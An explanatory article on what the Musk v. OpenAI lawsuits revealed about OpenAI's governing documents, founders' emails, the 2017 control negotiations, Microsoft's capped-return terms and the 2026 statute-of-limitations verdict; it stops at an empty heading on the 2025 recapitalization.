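# What the Musk v. OpenAI lawsuits revealed about OpenAI's governance documents

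## The lawsuits and the documents that govern OpenAI

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit), with the stated aim of developing AI for the good of humanity. The nonprofit later set up for-profit companies under it to raise money from investors, mainly Microsoft. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity he had helped fund into a business that enriched them. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit, and that he was trying to hinder a competitor. In May 2026 a federal jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late.

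At the start of 2024, outsiders who wanted to know who controlled OpenAI had the nonprofit's founding certificate, its annual tax filings and whatever OpenAI chose to put on its website. The contracts that set the investors' returns and the managers' duties were private. The lawsuits made some of this private material public, along with founders' emails, internal planning papers and sworn testimony.

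### The governing documents and who can read them

No single document governs OpenAI. Several kinds do, and they differ in legal force and in who may see them.

| Document | What it settles | Who can normally read it | Where it applies at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Creates a corporation and states its purpose | Anyone, by request to the state that holds it | The OpenAI nonprofit; since October 2025 also OpenAI Group, the for-profit arm |
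| Bylaws | Internal rules on the board, votes and officers | Directors, officers and any shareholders; usually not the public | The same two corporations |
| Operating agreement | Who controls a limited liability company, what its managers owe, how its owners share profits | The parties to it | OpenAI Global, LLC, which took Microsoft's 2023 investment, and OpenAI's other limited liability companies |
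| OpenAI Charter | Principles for developing advanced AI | Anyone, on OpenAI's website since April 2018 | OpenAI as a whole |
| Investor term sheet | The main conditions on which an investor puts in money | The company and the investor | The for-profit companies, from 2019 |

The OpenAI Charter is a published statement of principles, not a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call a "charter". Its force over managers and investors depends on whether a binding contract refers to it, and outsiders could not check the contracts.

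The public filing for a limited liability company also contains much less information than the one for a corporation. Delaware requires little more than a name and a registered address, and leaves the rest to the private operating agreement. So the state's records described the charity's purpose fairly clearly but included almost nothing about how the company beneath it worked. Bylaws are partly public, because a US charity must generally let people inspect its application for tax exemption, including any bylaws it attached. It doesn't have to release every later version.

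The number of companies involved made OpenAI's governance even harder to understand. The defendants listed in the counterclaims that OpenAI (2025) filed against Musk include at least eleven entities for the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. Each such partnership or limited liability company has its own governing agreement.

From its founding, OpenAI stated in its reports to the US tax authorities that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. WIRED asked for those records in December 2023, a month after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman. OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations, according to the summary of WIRED's article in RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024). A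 spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the policy had changed in 2022 and presented the change as a move toward the usual industry practice of not distributing internal documents, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024).

OpenAI's promise to provide its governing documents on request created no duty to keep doing so, because the tax form only asks nonprofits which documents they disclose voluntarily. A follow-up WIRED article, reposted by LeadingAge Ohio, found that two other nonprofits linked to Altman, OpenResearch and UBI Charitable, had given the same answer on the form for years and then also withheld their documents. It is unclear whether anyone had asked for OpenAI's documents while the offer was open. The timing still mattered, because the rules defining the board's powers were no longer available on request when those powers had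 just become front-page news.

### From the first complaint to the verdict

Musk filed his first suit in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024 and based it largely on what he called OpenAI's founding agreement. He withdrew it that June, before the judge ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss it.

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court, in *Musk v. Altman* (number 4:24-cv-04722), over which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) put fraud first, alleging that Altman and Brockman had won his support with promises they did not intend to keep. *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that by October OpenAI had moved to dismiss this suit too. Musk responded by expanding it on 14 November 2024. *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) listed 26 claims, the number often given in accounts of the case. They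 ranged from self-dealing to racketeering, though the racketeering claims were already in the August complaint. The amended complaint also added Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI as plaintiffs, and Microsoft as a defendant.

Musk also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's planned change of structure until the trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial on the central question, and Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said his side would accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use donated property only for the donor's charitable purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if they had. Fortune put the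 donations at around $45 million, but by the time of the trial the usual figure was $38 million.

The early trial was postponed from autumn 2025 to spring 2026, and OpenAI completed its recapitalization in the meantime. OpenAI also filed counterclaims accusing Musk of a years-long campaign of harassment, and Gonzalez Rogers allowed them to proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

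OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment in October 2025, a ruling without a trial when no facts are genuinely in dispute. It argued that no charitable trust existed and that Musk would lack standing to enforce one. The judge denied the request in January 2026. She found the evidence unclear but sufficient for a jury to weigh Musk's account that he had attached "two fundamental terms" to his gifts, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted her. The terms were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. She also narrowed the claims against Microsoft.

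Musk narrowed the case himself in its last weeks. He changed the remedies he wanted, asking among other things for Altman's removal, and on 25 April 2026 he dropped his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Three claims went to trial:

- breach of charitable trust, against the OpenAI defendants;
- unjust enrichment, meaning that those defendants had profited at the charity's expense;
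- aiding and abetting the breach of trust, against Microsoft.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers split the proceedings into a liability phase and a remedies phase. The nine jurors were only advisory, so the final decision was hers. The trial opened on 27 April. The jurors heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and began deliberating on the morning of 18 May. The remedies phase started while they deliberated. Musk's damages expert had been explaining for about an hour how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk interrupted to report a verdict. Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims.

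### What the jury did not decide

According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which concerned the statute of limitations. The deadline for bringing a claim of breach of charitable trust is three years. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. The technology site devtake gave three cut-off dates for the claims: 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, which are three and two years before Musk's federal complaint, and 14 November 2021, three years before the amended complaint that added Microsoft.

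The jury therefore made no finding on any of these points:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
- whether OpenAI, Altman or Brockman breached one;
- whether anyone enriched themselves unjustly;
- whether Microsoft knowingly helped;
- what OpenAI would have owed, or would have had to undo, if Musk had been right.

Musk called this outcome a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, told reporters that the decision was substantive because it meant Musk had held back his claims until he could use them as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt is partly right. The judge had let the case reach a jury because Musk's timeline, if true, put his claims inside the deadline, and the jurors did not accept that timeline. But they gave no reasons, and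 the form had no question about Musk's motives. Their finding also concerned only Musk, a founder, donor and former director who had known the company from the inside, so it is not evidence that the general public could have learned the same things by 2021.

Parts of the lawsuit remained open after the verdict. Only three of Musk's original claims had gone to trial, and the judge had set aside the rest along with OpenAI's counterclaims. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims.

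Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A party can usually appeal only after the trial court has resolved every claim, so Steven Molo, his lead trial lawyer, planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early. She doubted the appeal would succeed. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and she regarded the question of when the deadline ran out as factual. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Toberoff replied that the ruling had "major legal components as well", DIGIT reported. The status of the appeal in December 2026 is unclear. The reports from May describe it as announced and in preparation, and do not record a filing.

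### How private papers became public

Most documents in a lawsuit change hands in discovery, when each side must give the other side's lawyers relevant material without making it public. In September 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce key planning documents for its restructuring, according to the case history in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. OpenAI had objected that the information could influence a future takeover bid by Musk or future investments by Microsoft. The order gave Musk's lawyers the documents, but the public had to wait until someone used them in court.

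Court filings are public by default, so either side can make documents public by quoting them in a motion or attaching them as exhibits. A plaintiff can also attach them to a complaint, as Musk did with early emails. If the other side considers the material confidential, it can ask the judge to seal it, and the public version then has passages blacked out, as OpenAI's motion for summary judgment did. The judge can later unseal the material. By early February 2026, the filings had exposed parts of Brockman's personal journal from OpenAI's early years, and authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York were demanding the journal for their own case.

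Trial exhibits were the largest source of documents, with hundreds presented to the jury. One batch, released around 1 May, included emails from 2015 about OpenAI's founding, receipts for Tesla cars, and Musk's correspondence with video game designers.

OpenAI also published material without waiting for the court. Days after the first suit, it posted a selection of its correspondence with Musk on its website, and in 2025 it posted its counterclaims there. OpenAI had declined to hand over its governing documents a few months before it released the private emails, which helped its defence.

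Readers of this record have to allow for what each side was trying to prove. Musk's lawyers looked for signs of a broken promise, while OpenAI's looked for signs that Musk had wanted control of the company. Musk's lawyers pressed Brockman on a journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Each side could answer a misleading excerpt with the rest of the exchange, which makes the record more reliable than a press release from either side. Observers still drew opposite lessons from it. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but now had "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" permanently on view. Savitt maintained that everything except Musk's own testimony supported OpenAI's account.

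The court also narrowed the record. In August 2025 the magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, at least temporarily, from seeking more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for its assets. In April 2026 Gonzalez Rogers closed a hearing to the public without giving a reason, according to Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). The claims that went to trial depended on what the founders had told Musk and when he learned of their plans, so the lawyers had good reason to produce emails on those subjects but very little reason to produce a complete, current set of bylaws and operating agreements.

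## What the founding papers and early emails showed

OpenAI's incorporator, Jonathan Levy, created the nonprofit on 8 December 2015 by filing a certificate of incorporation in Delaware. Its bylaws took effect the following month. OpenAI later had to file both documents with California's registry of charities, and its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes their full text. The emails from Musk's lawsuits show what the founders had discussed beforehand, so outsiders can now compare their plans with the terms they adopted.

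### The certificate and its amendment

The 2015 certificate stated that the nonprofit's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It said the technology "will benefit the public" and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person". A later article of the certificate irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to these purposes and barred its income and assets from benefiting directors, officers or any other private person. If the nonprofit closed, its remaining assets would go to another charity or a government.

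The certificate did not define "when applicable", and it did not forbid the nonprofit to own a for-profit company.

OpenAI replaced this wording on 23 April 2020, according to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. Both versions appear in *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent to California's attorney general. The new text introduced artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

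| | Certificate of December 2015 | Amended certificate of April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of purpose | Charitable and/or educational | Charitable |
| Specific purpose | To fund AI research, development and distribution | To "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by doing or funding research |
| Sharing | "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |
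| Safety | No mention | The corporation may support safe development and related policy research |
| Private gain | Not organized for it | Not organized for it |

The change to the sharing clause matters most. Open-sourcing a technology means publishing it for others to use and modify, whereas a company can distribute a technology by selling access and keeping the code private. OpenAI launched its language model GPT-3 two months after the amendment and began offering its models to developers through an online interface.

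Some accounts confuse the two versions. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes Exhibit 16 as the articles filed on 8 December 2015 but quotes the 2020 wording. A restated certificate normally gives the date of the original filing, which may explain the mistake. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, also linked the AGI mission to the 2015 incorporation. Readers of these accounts would miss that the founding certificate mentioned open source, and would assume that Musk donated under a purpose clause that OpenAI adopted only later.

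The petitioners argue that the amendment was illegal. They say OpenAI had to keep using gifts received before 2020, and whatever it built with them, for the original purpose. They also allege that OpenAI dropped open source to increase profits, though they concede that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI. The original clause weakens their argument because the phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" left OpenAI a lot of discretion.

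The founders' emails suggest they wanted that discretion. In June 2015 Musk and Altman agreed to keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back, according to OpenAI's counterclaims. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the lab got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share science", and Musk agreed.

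OpenAI told the authorities something different. In its application for tax exemption that September, it wrote that it would share its software "under open source software licenses", according to *The Ultimate Objective Is to Make AI Self-Aware & Autonomous* (Beaty, 2024), an Associated Press story reposted under that title. In its 2017 California registration, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in its annual tax filings and found that similar wording disappeared in 2018, two years before the certificate changed. Musk had known since January 2016 that the lab expected to become more secretive, but the public would not have learned this from its official papers.

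### The 2015 plans for controlling the technology

Altman first wrote to Musk about an AI lab in May 2015, suggesting that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". In June he sent a five-part plan under which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that required when it was unclear, and he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman thought whoever ran the research team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board". Musk replied, "Agree on all."

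By October the plan was for a Safety Board that would start with Altman and Musk and perhaps add three more members within a year. Altman called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, so the researchers could not have released such work on their own. In the same email, he asked Musk for money. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

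In November 2015 Altman proposed a more formal rule. The lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this requirement. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit linked to Y Combinator, the startup investor where he worked. Musk objected to that link and to paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock, which he thought confused their incentives. He wrote that it was "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with shareholders and a charity beside it. In another exchange that month he suggested an independent charity that would keep any surplus in its reserves. The founders chose the charity. Because Musk had suggested both structures, both sides in the lawsuits could quote his emails.

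No binding document is known to contain any of these safeguards. The bylaws of January 2016 include no safety board and no rule on dangerous releases. They allow between one and seven directors, who are also the corporation's only members. As members, the directors elect and remove one another, and only they can amend the bylaws. The certificate, however, states that the corporation has no members. The board could have used its general powers to stop a release or set up a safety committee. But officers did not need permission to release anything, and a later majority of the board could have dissolved the committee.

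The five-person group did not appear either. The California registration listed three directors in August 2017: Musk, Altman and Christopher Clark. Clark was also president, a post that the bylaws equate with chief executive, so OpenAI had not adopted Altman's idea of keeping the person in charge off the board. It is unknown whether any employment contract mentioned the consent rule or whether OpenAI later added it to its bylaws.

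The bylaws left out a specific check on dangerous releases that the founders had discussed. The omission is significant because Musk had called governance critical when asked for money, yet he then sat on the board for two years under those bylaws.

### The 2017 negotiation over equity and control

Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit by December 2016, when he wrote to colleagues at his company Neuralink that it "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He was concerned about speed because Google's DeepMind was moving very fast. In July 2017 he suggested to Brockman and Sutskever that competition from China might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a sequence: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unspecified date.

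The founders then argued about who would control the company. Zilis, who worked for Musk, met Brockman and Sutskever in August and reported their terms. They would accept Musk having more control if he gave the company more of his time, but not if he gave it less. They also insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI and that Musk's control would end after two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. Later that month his money manager, Jared Birchall, asked whether to keep withholding the usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk said yes.

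In September Birchall sent Musk a table of proposed shareholdings. Musk would own 51.20% of the new company, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which left about 16% for everyone else. OpenAI's counterclaims allege that Musk demanded a majority stake and said he needed the money to build an $80 billion colony on Mars. But Birchall's covering note called it the table "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". By that point, at least, Musk's co-founders were willing to let him own most of the company.

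The board was harder to settle. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one for each of the others, which would have given Musk half the votes. Musk wanted the right to appoint four members, which would have given him a majority if the others kept one seat each. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. OpenAI's counterclaims quote only the first half of that sentence, but add that he wanted sole control "at least in the short term". Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

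OpenAI alleges that Musk also told Birchall to incorporate a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., which was registered in Delaware on 15 September 2017. A text from Musk that month about creating "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya" supports the allegation.

Brockman and Sutskever then emailed their objections to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They were uneasy about Altman too, and told him they could not understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much.

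Musk replied, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he would be a fool giving them free money to create a startup. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever were also willing to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else.

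In his private journal, Brockman called cutting Musk out "morally bankrupt." The entry is strong evidence that he knew Musk would have a grievance, but much weaker evidence of a promise, since someone can think he is treating a partner badly without having broken an agreement. The entry concerns excluding Musk, so it doesn't show that Brockman thought a for-profit company was wrong in itself.

In a January 2018 email, Musk warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He named two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and wrote that expanding OpenAI would need far more donated money and a stronger board. In its counterclaims, OpenAI quotes the warning but omits the passage about donations, and presents the email as part of a campaign to absorb OpenAI into Tesla. Musk did propose this, and the others refused. He left the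 board on 21 February 2018.

### Whether there was a founding promise

Musk contends that the founders made a bargain and OpenAI broke it. He gave about $38 million to a charity whose certificate ruled out private gain and irrevocably dedicated its property to public purposes. When his co-founders wanted a company of their own in 2017, he told them either to leave or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and they assured him that they would keep it one. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, his lawyers argued that the defendants built up billions of dollars in assets under "that charitable shelter" and then turned them into "a wealth machine" for themselves, Microsoft and other insiders. They asked that the gains be returned to the charity and that Musk receive none of them.

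Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged at trial that he had no contract setting terms for his gifts. He said he had relied on his understanding of the mission and had reviewed the corporate charter (the certificate of incorporation). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. According to Fortune (2025), Gonzalez Rogers had asked a year earlier why anyone would put in tens of millions without a written contract, and Toberoff had answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust".

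OpenAI argues that Musk gave without conditions, supported a for-profit company as long as he would run it, and left when the others refused. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) added that the money had not come directly from him. He gave it to Y Combinator and to charitable funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity, which took legal control of it and later passed it on. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, did not object. When his lawyers had to name the restrictions, they pointed to the certificate and other public statements of OpenAI's aims, which apply to every donor's gift.

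The documents support OpenAI on the narrow question of whether it had a private agreement with Musk. The judge dismissed his claim for breach of an express contract, and he abandoned his claim for an implied one in October 2025. The bylaws gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless the board decided otherwise. The 2017 assurances are weak evidence of an agreement. Altman's word "enthusiastic" describes an attitude, and Musk probably would not have demanded a firm commitment if he thought he already had one. The assurances also came too late to explain most of his giving. His quarterly gifts had stopped by August, before the assurances, and afterwards he mainly contributed towards OpenAI's rent, until September 2020. The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 also came too late to have persuaded him to make the earlier gifts.

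Musk's case is stronger on the certificate. It was binding and in force when he donated, and its limits on private gain applied regardless of what he wanted in 2017. If he was willing to turn the project into a company under his control, that damages his credibility as a defender of the charity, but it did not release OpenAI from its duties to the public. Law360 quoted Gonzalez Rogers in March 2025 calling it "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, and the jury never reached that question.

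Even so, the certificate was less restrictive than Musk's account implies. It barred private people from profiting from the nonprofit's own assets, but it did not stop the nonprofit from setting up a company with outside investors. Even the petitioners who accuse OpenAI of breaking charity law call the structure it adopted in 2019 "technically acceptable". Whether investors gained at the charity's expense depends on the terms they received.

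The two sides also disagreed less about the law than their rhetoric suggested. OpenAI's motion cited a 1953 California case, *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County*, for the rule that a charity holds all its assets for the purposes in its founding articles. The petitioners rely on the same case. OpenAI thus accepted that its certificate limited how it could use donated money. But it denied that Musk had attached any further condition, or that a donor in his position could sue to enforce the limits. In Delaware, that role belongs to the attorney general, who represents the people a charity exists to benefit.

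## What the filings showed about the for-profit company's terms

On 31 August 2018, six months after Musk left OpenAI's board, Altman emailed him a term sheet for a new company, OpenAI LP. The 2017 talks about a company under Musk's control had failed, and Altman planned to raise money from outside investors while the nonprofit stayed in charge. The term sheet became a trial exhibit, so outsiders can compare it with the terms Microsoft later received.

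### The 2018 term sheet and the capped profit

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. In this kind of company a general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits. The OpenAI nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

The term sheet began with a warning box, according to The Verge. It called OpenAI LP a high-risk investment and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The terms put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit and said that OpenAI LP might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash. The duties of the nonprofit's board would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners".

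Directors of an ordinary company owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if the directors breach those duties. Under the term sheet, investors would have had little ground to complain that the board had given up returns for safety. The quoted clauses allowed the board to put the mission first but gave no outsider the power to make it do so.

Altman told Musk he was inclined to take no equity, so that he would be "completely unconflicted". Zilis forwarded the papers to Birchall, Musk's money manager, who called the plan a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it fitted OpenAI's talk of a noble cause. He had a point about the investors' motives, but OpenAI asked investors to think of their money as a gift, which an ordinary company doesn't do. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. Musk asked him to "be explicit" that Musk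 had no financial interest in the for-profit arm, according to OpenAI's motion for summary judgment.

The announcement *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) described a capped profit, in which each investor would negotiate a limit on returns and anything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in OpenAI LP, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

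### Microsoft's target redemptions

OpenAI's contracts used the term "target redemption" for the total an investor could receive. Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, a dossier compiled from the court file, gives the targets for Microsoft's three main investments, citing the January 2026 summary judgment order and the pretrial statement.

| Date | Investment | Target redemption | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
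| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 |

Trial testimony supports the total. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reported that the memo projected a $92 billion return on the $13 billion. The $92 billion covered all three Microsoft investments, so a press report of a $500 billion cap on the first investment does not fit these figures.

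The multiples fell, as OpenAI had predicted, but the 2023 investment was ten times the size of the first, so its cap was three times as high in dollars. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found in the court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure, its cloud computing business, than from any capped return.

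Nadella defended the terms by saying the return could just as easily have been zero. Microsoft spent much more than it invested. Michael Wetter, its head of corporate development, put its total spending related to OpenAI at "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, including infrastructure and hosting, according to GeekWire. He put the direct revenue at about $9.5 billion through March 2025.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to meet everyone's targets under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, about 2.2% of that total, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). This was 100 times the $60.8 million value placed on the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. Ithildin put the target for Aestas, the company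 that held employees' interests, at $150 billion.

Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was really 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. His comparison is fair if OpenAI became moderately successful, but it understates the nonprofit's position if OpenAI became enormously profitable, because the nonprofit would also receive everything left after all the targets were met. The value of that right depended on whether the targets stayed fixed.

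### How a rising cap reduced the nonprofit's claim

According to a footnote in the 2023 memo, at least one of Microsoft's targets would increase by 20% a year starting in 2025. Ithildin applies the increase only to the $60 billion target. Luciano-Adams applies it to the whole $92 billion, along with an adjustment for inflation, and reports that it would continue until Microsoft had received the target amount.

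The table uses the narrower version. It leaves out inflation and assumes that OpenAI makes no payments in the meantime, that no other investor's target rises, and that OpenAI eventually pays out $400 billion in total. The last column excludes the nonprofit's $6.08 billion target.

| Yearly rises of 20% | Target for the 2023 investment | Microsoft's total | Everyone's targets | Left over for the nonprofit |
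|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 billion | $92 billion | $275 billion | $125 billion |
| 1 | $72 billion | $104 billion | $287 billion | $113 billion |
| 3 | $104 billion | $136 billion | $319 billion | $81 billion |
| 5 | $149 billion | $181 billion | $364 billion | $36 billion |

Five increases would thus move about $89 billion from the nonprofit's remainder to Microsoft. If the increase applied to the whole $92 billion, Microsoft's total would reach about $229 billion, everyone's combined targets would exceed $400 billion, and nothing would be left for the nonprofit. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo was apparently using this reading when he said the $92 billion would more than double in under four years.

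Some increase can be justified, because a fixed limit loses value while investors wait, which gives them a reason to press for early payouts. But with the limit rising 20% a year, OpenAI's eventual payouts would have had to grow quickly just to keep the nonprofit's remainder from shrinking. OpenAI's 2019 announcement described a limit agreed in advance and did not mention that it might rise.

### Microsoft's approval rights

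The same announcement said the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP, but an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described a restriction on that control. The partnership agreement required limited partners to approve "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Votes depended on how much each partner had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone, GeekWire reported. Wetter testified that Microsoft's share of the capital had at one point reached 98%.

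These rights let Microsoft block certain decisions but not force any, so they fell short of the control that Musk's lawyers claimed. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and Wetter said it had never rejected a request. Still, the veto covered decisions the nonprofit might have needed to make for its mission. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that, to avoid a dangerous race, it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values even if investors received nothing. Unless the agreement made an exception, Microsoft could have blocked such a merger.

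### What was new and what stayed hidden

Some of the terms that attracted attention at trial were already public. Fortune had reported in January 2023 that Microsoft's limit was $92 billion and the limit for other investors and employees was about $150 billion.

| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| High-risk warning and priority of the mission | Already public since 2019 |
| Limit of 100 times for the first round, with any excess going to the nonprofit | Already public since 2019 |
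| Board's duties owed only to the nonprofit | Principle already public; the 2018 wording was new |
| Microsoft's $92 billion total | Already reported; confirmed at trial |
| Yearly increase of 20% | Already reported; confirmed at trial |
| Target for each Microsoft investment | Newly revealed |
| The nonprofit's $6.08 billion target | Newly revealed |
| Microsoft's approval rights under the 2019 agreement | Newly revealed |

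The most important document that appears not to have become public in full is the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company that received Microsoft's $10 billion in 2023. The Verge's list of exhibits through 1 May 2026 includes the term sheet, certificates of incorporation, tax returns and the parties' list of undisputed facts, but not this agreement. Lawyers may have introduced it later in the trial, but the press coverage describes only individual terms.

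Outsiders know that the agreement repeated the high-risk warning and put the mission and the OpenAI Charter ahead of profit. They also know the target redemptions. They do not have the text that would answer these questions:

- which targets rose by 20%, and whether earlier payments reduced the amount that rose;
- in what order OpenAI would pay investors, employees and the nonprofit;
- who could amend the agreement, and whether the nonprofit could lose its control;
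- whether anyone outside the company could enforce the priority of the mission.

Without the contracts, even basic facts about Microsoft's rights remain uncertain. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's early agreements gave it no rights to technology developed after AGI and that the 2025 restructuring added them. But Luciano-Adams reported that Molo said the 2023 agreement already covered AGI.

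In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI blacked out much of its account of how it created the for-profit company. In March 2026 the parties were still discussing how to handle an issue involving Microsoft's proprietary documents, according to *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

Musk had a way to learn more than the public could. In March 2023 he wrote online that he was confused about how a nonprofit he had funded had become a $30 billion for-profit company. That May he, Altman, Birchall and Musk's lawyer Alex Spiro arranged by text message for Spiro, and possibly Birchall, to review documents at OpenAI's headquarters about the company's structure and its relationship with Microsoft. Musk wrote that he wanted to know how all the companies related to the original charity, and that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". It is unclear from the messages in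 The Verge's summary which documents Musk's representatives saw, but the messages suggest that public sources could not answer even a co-founder's questions.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

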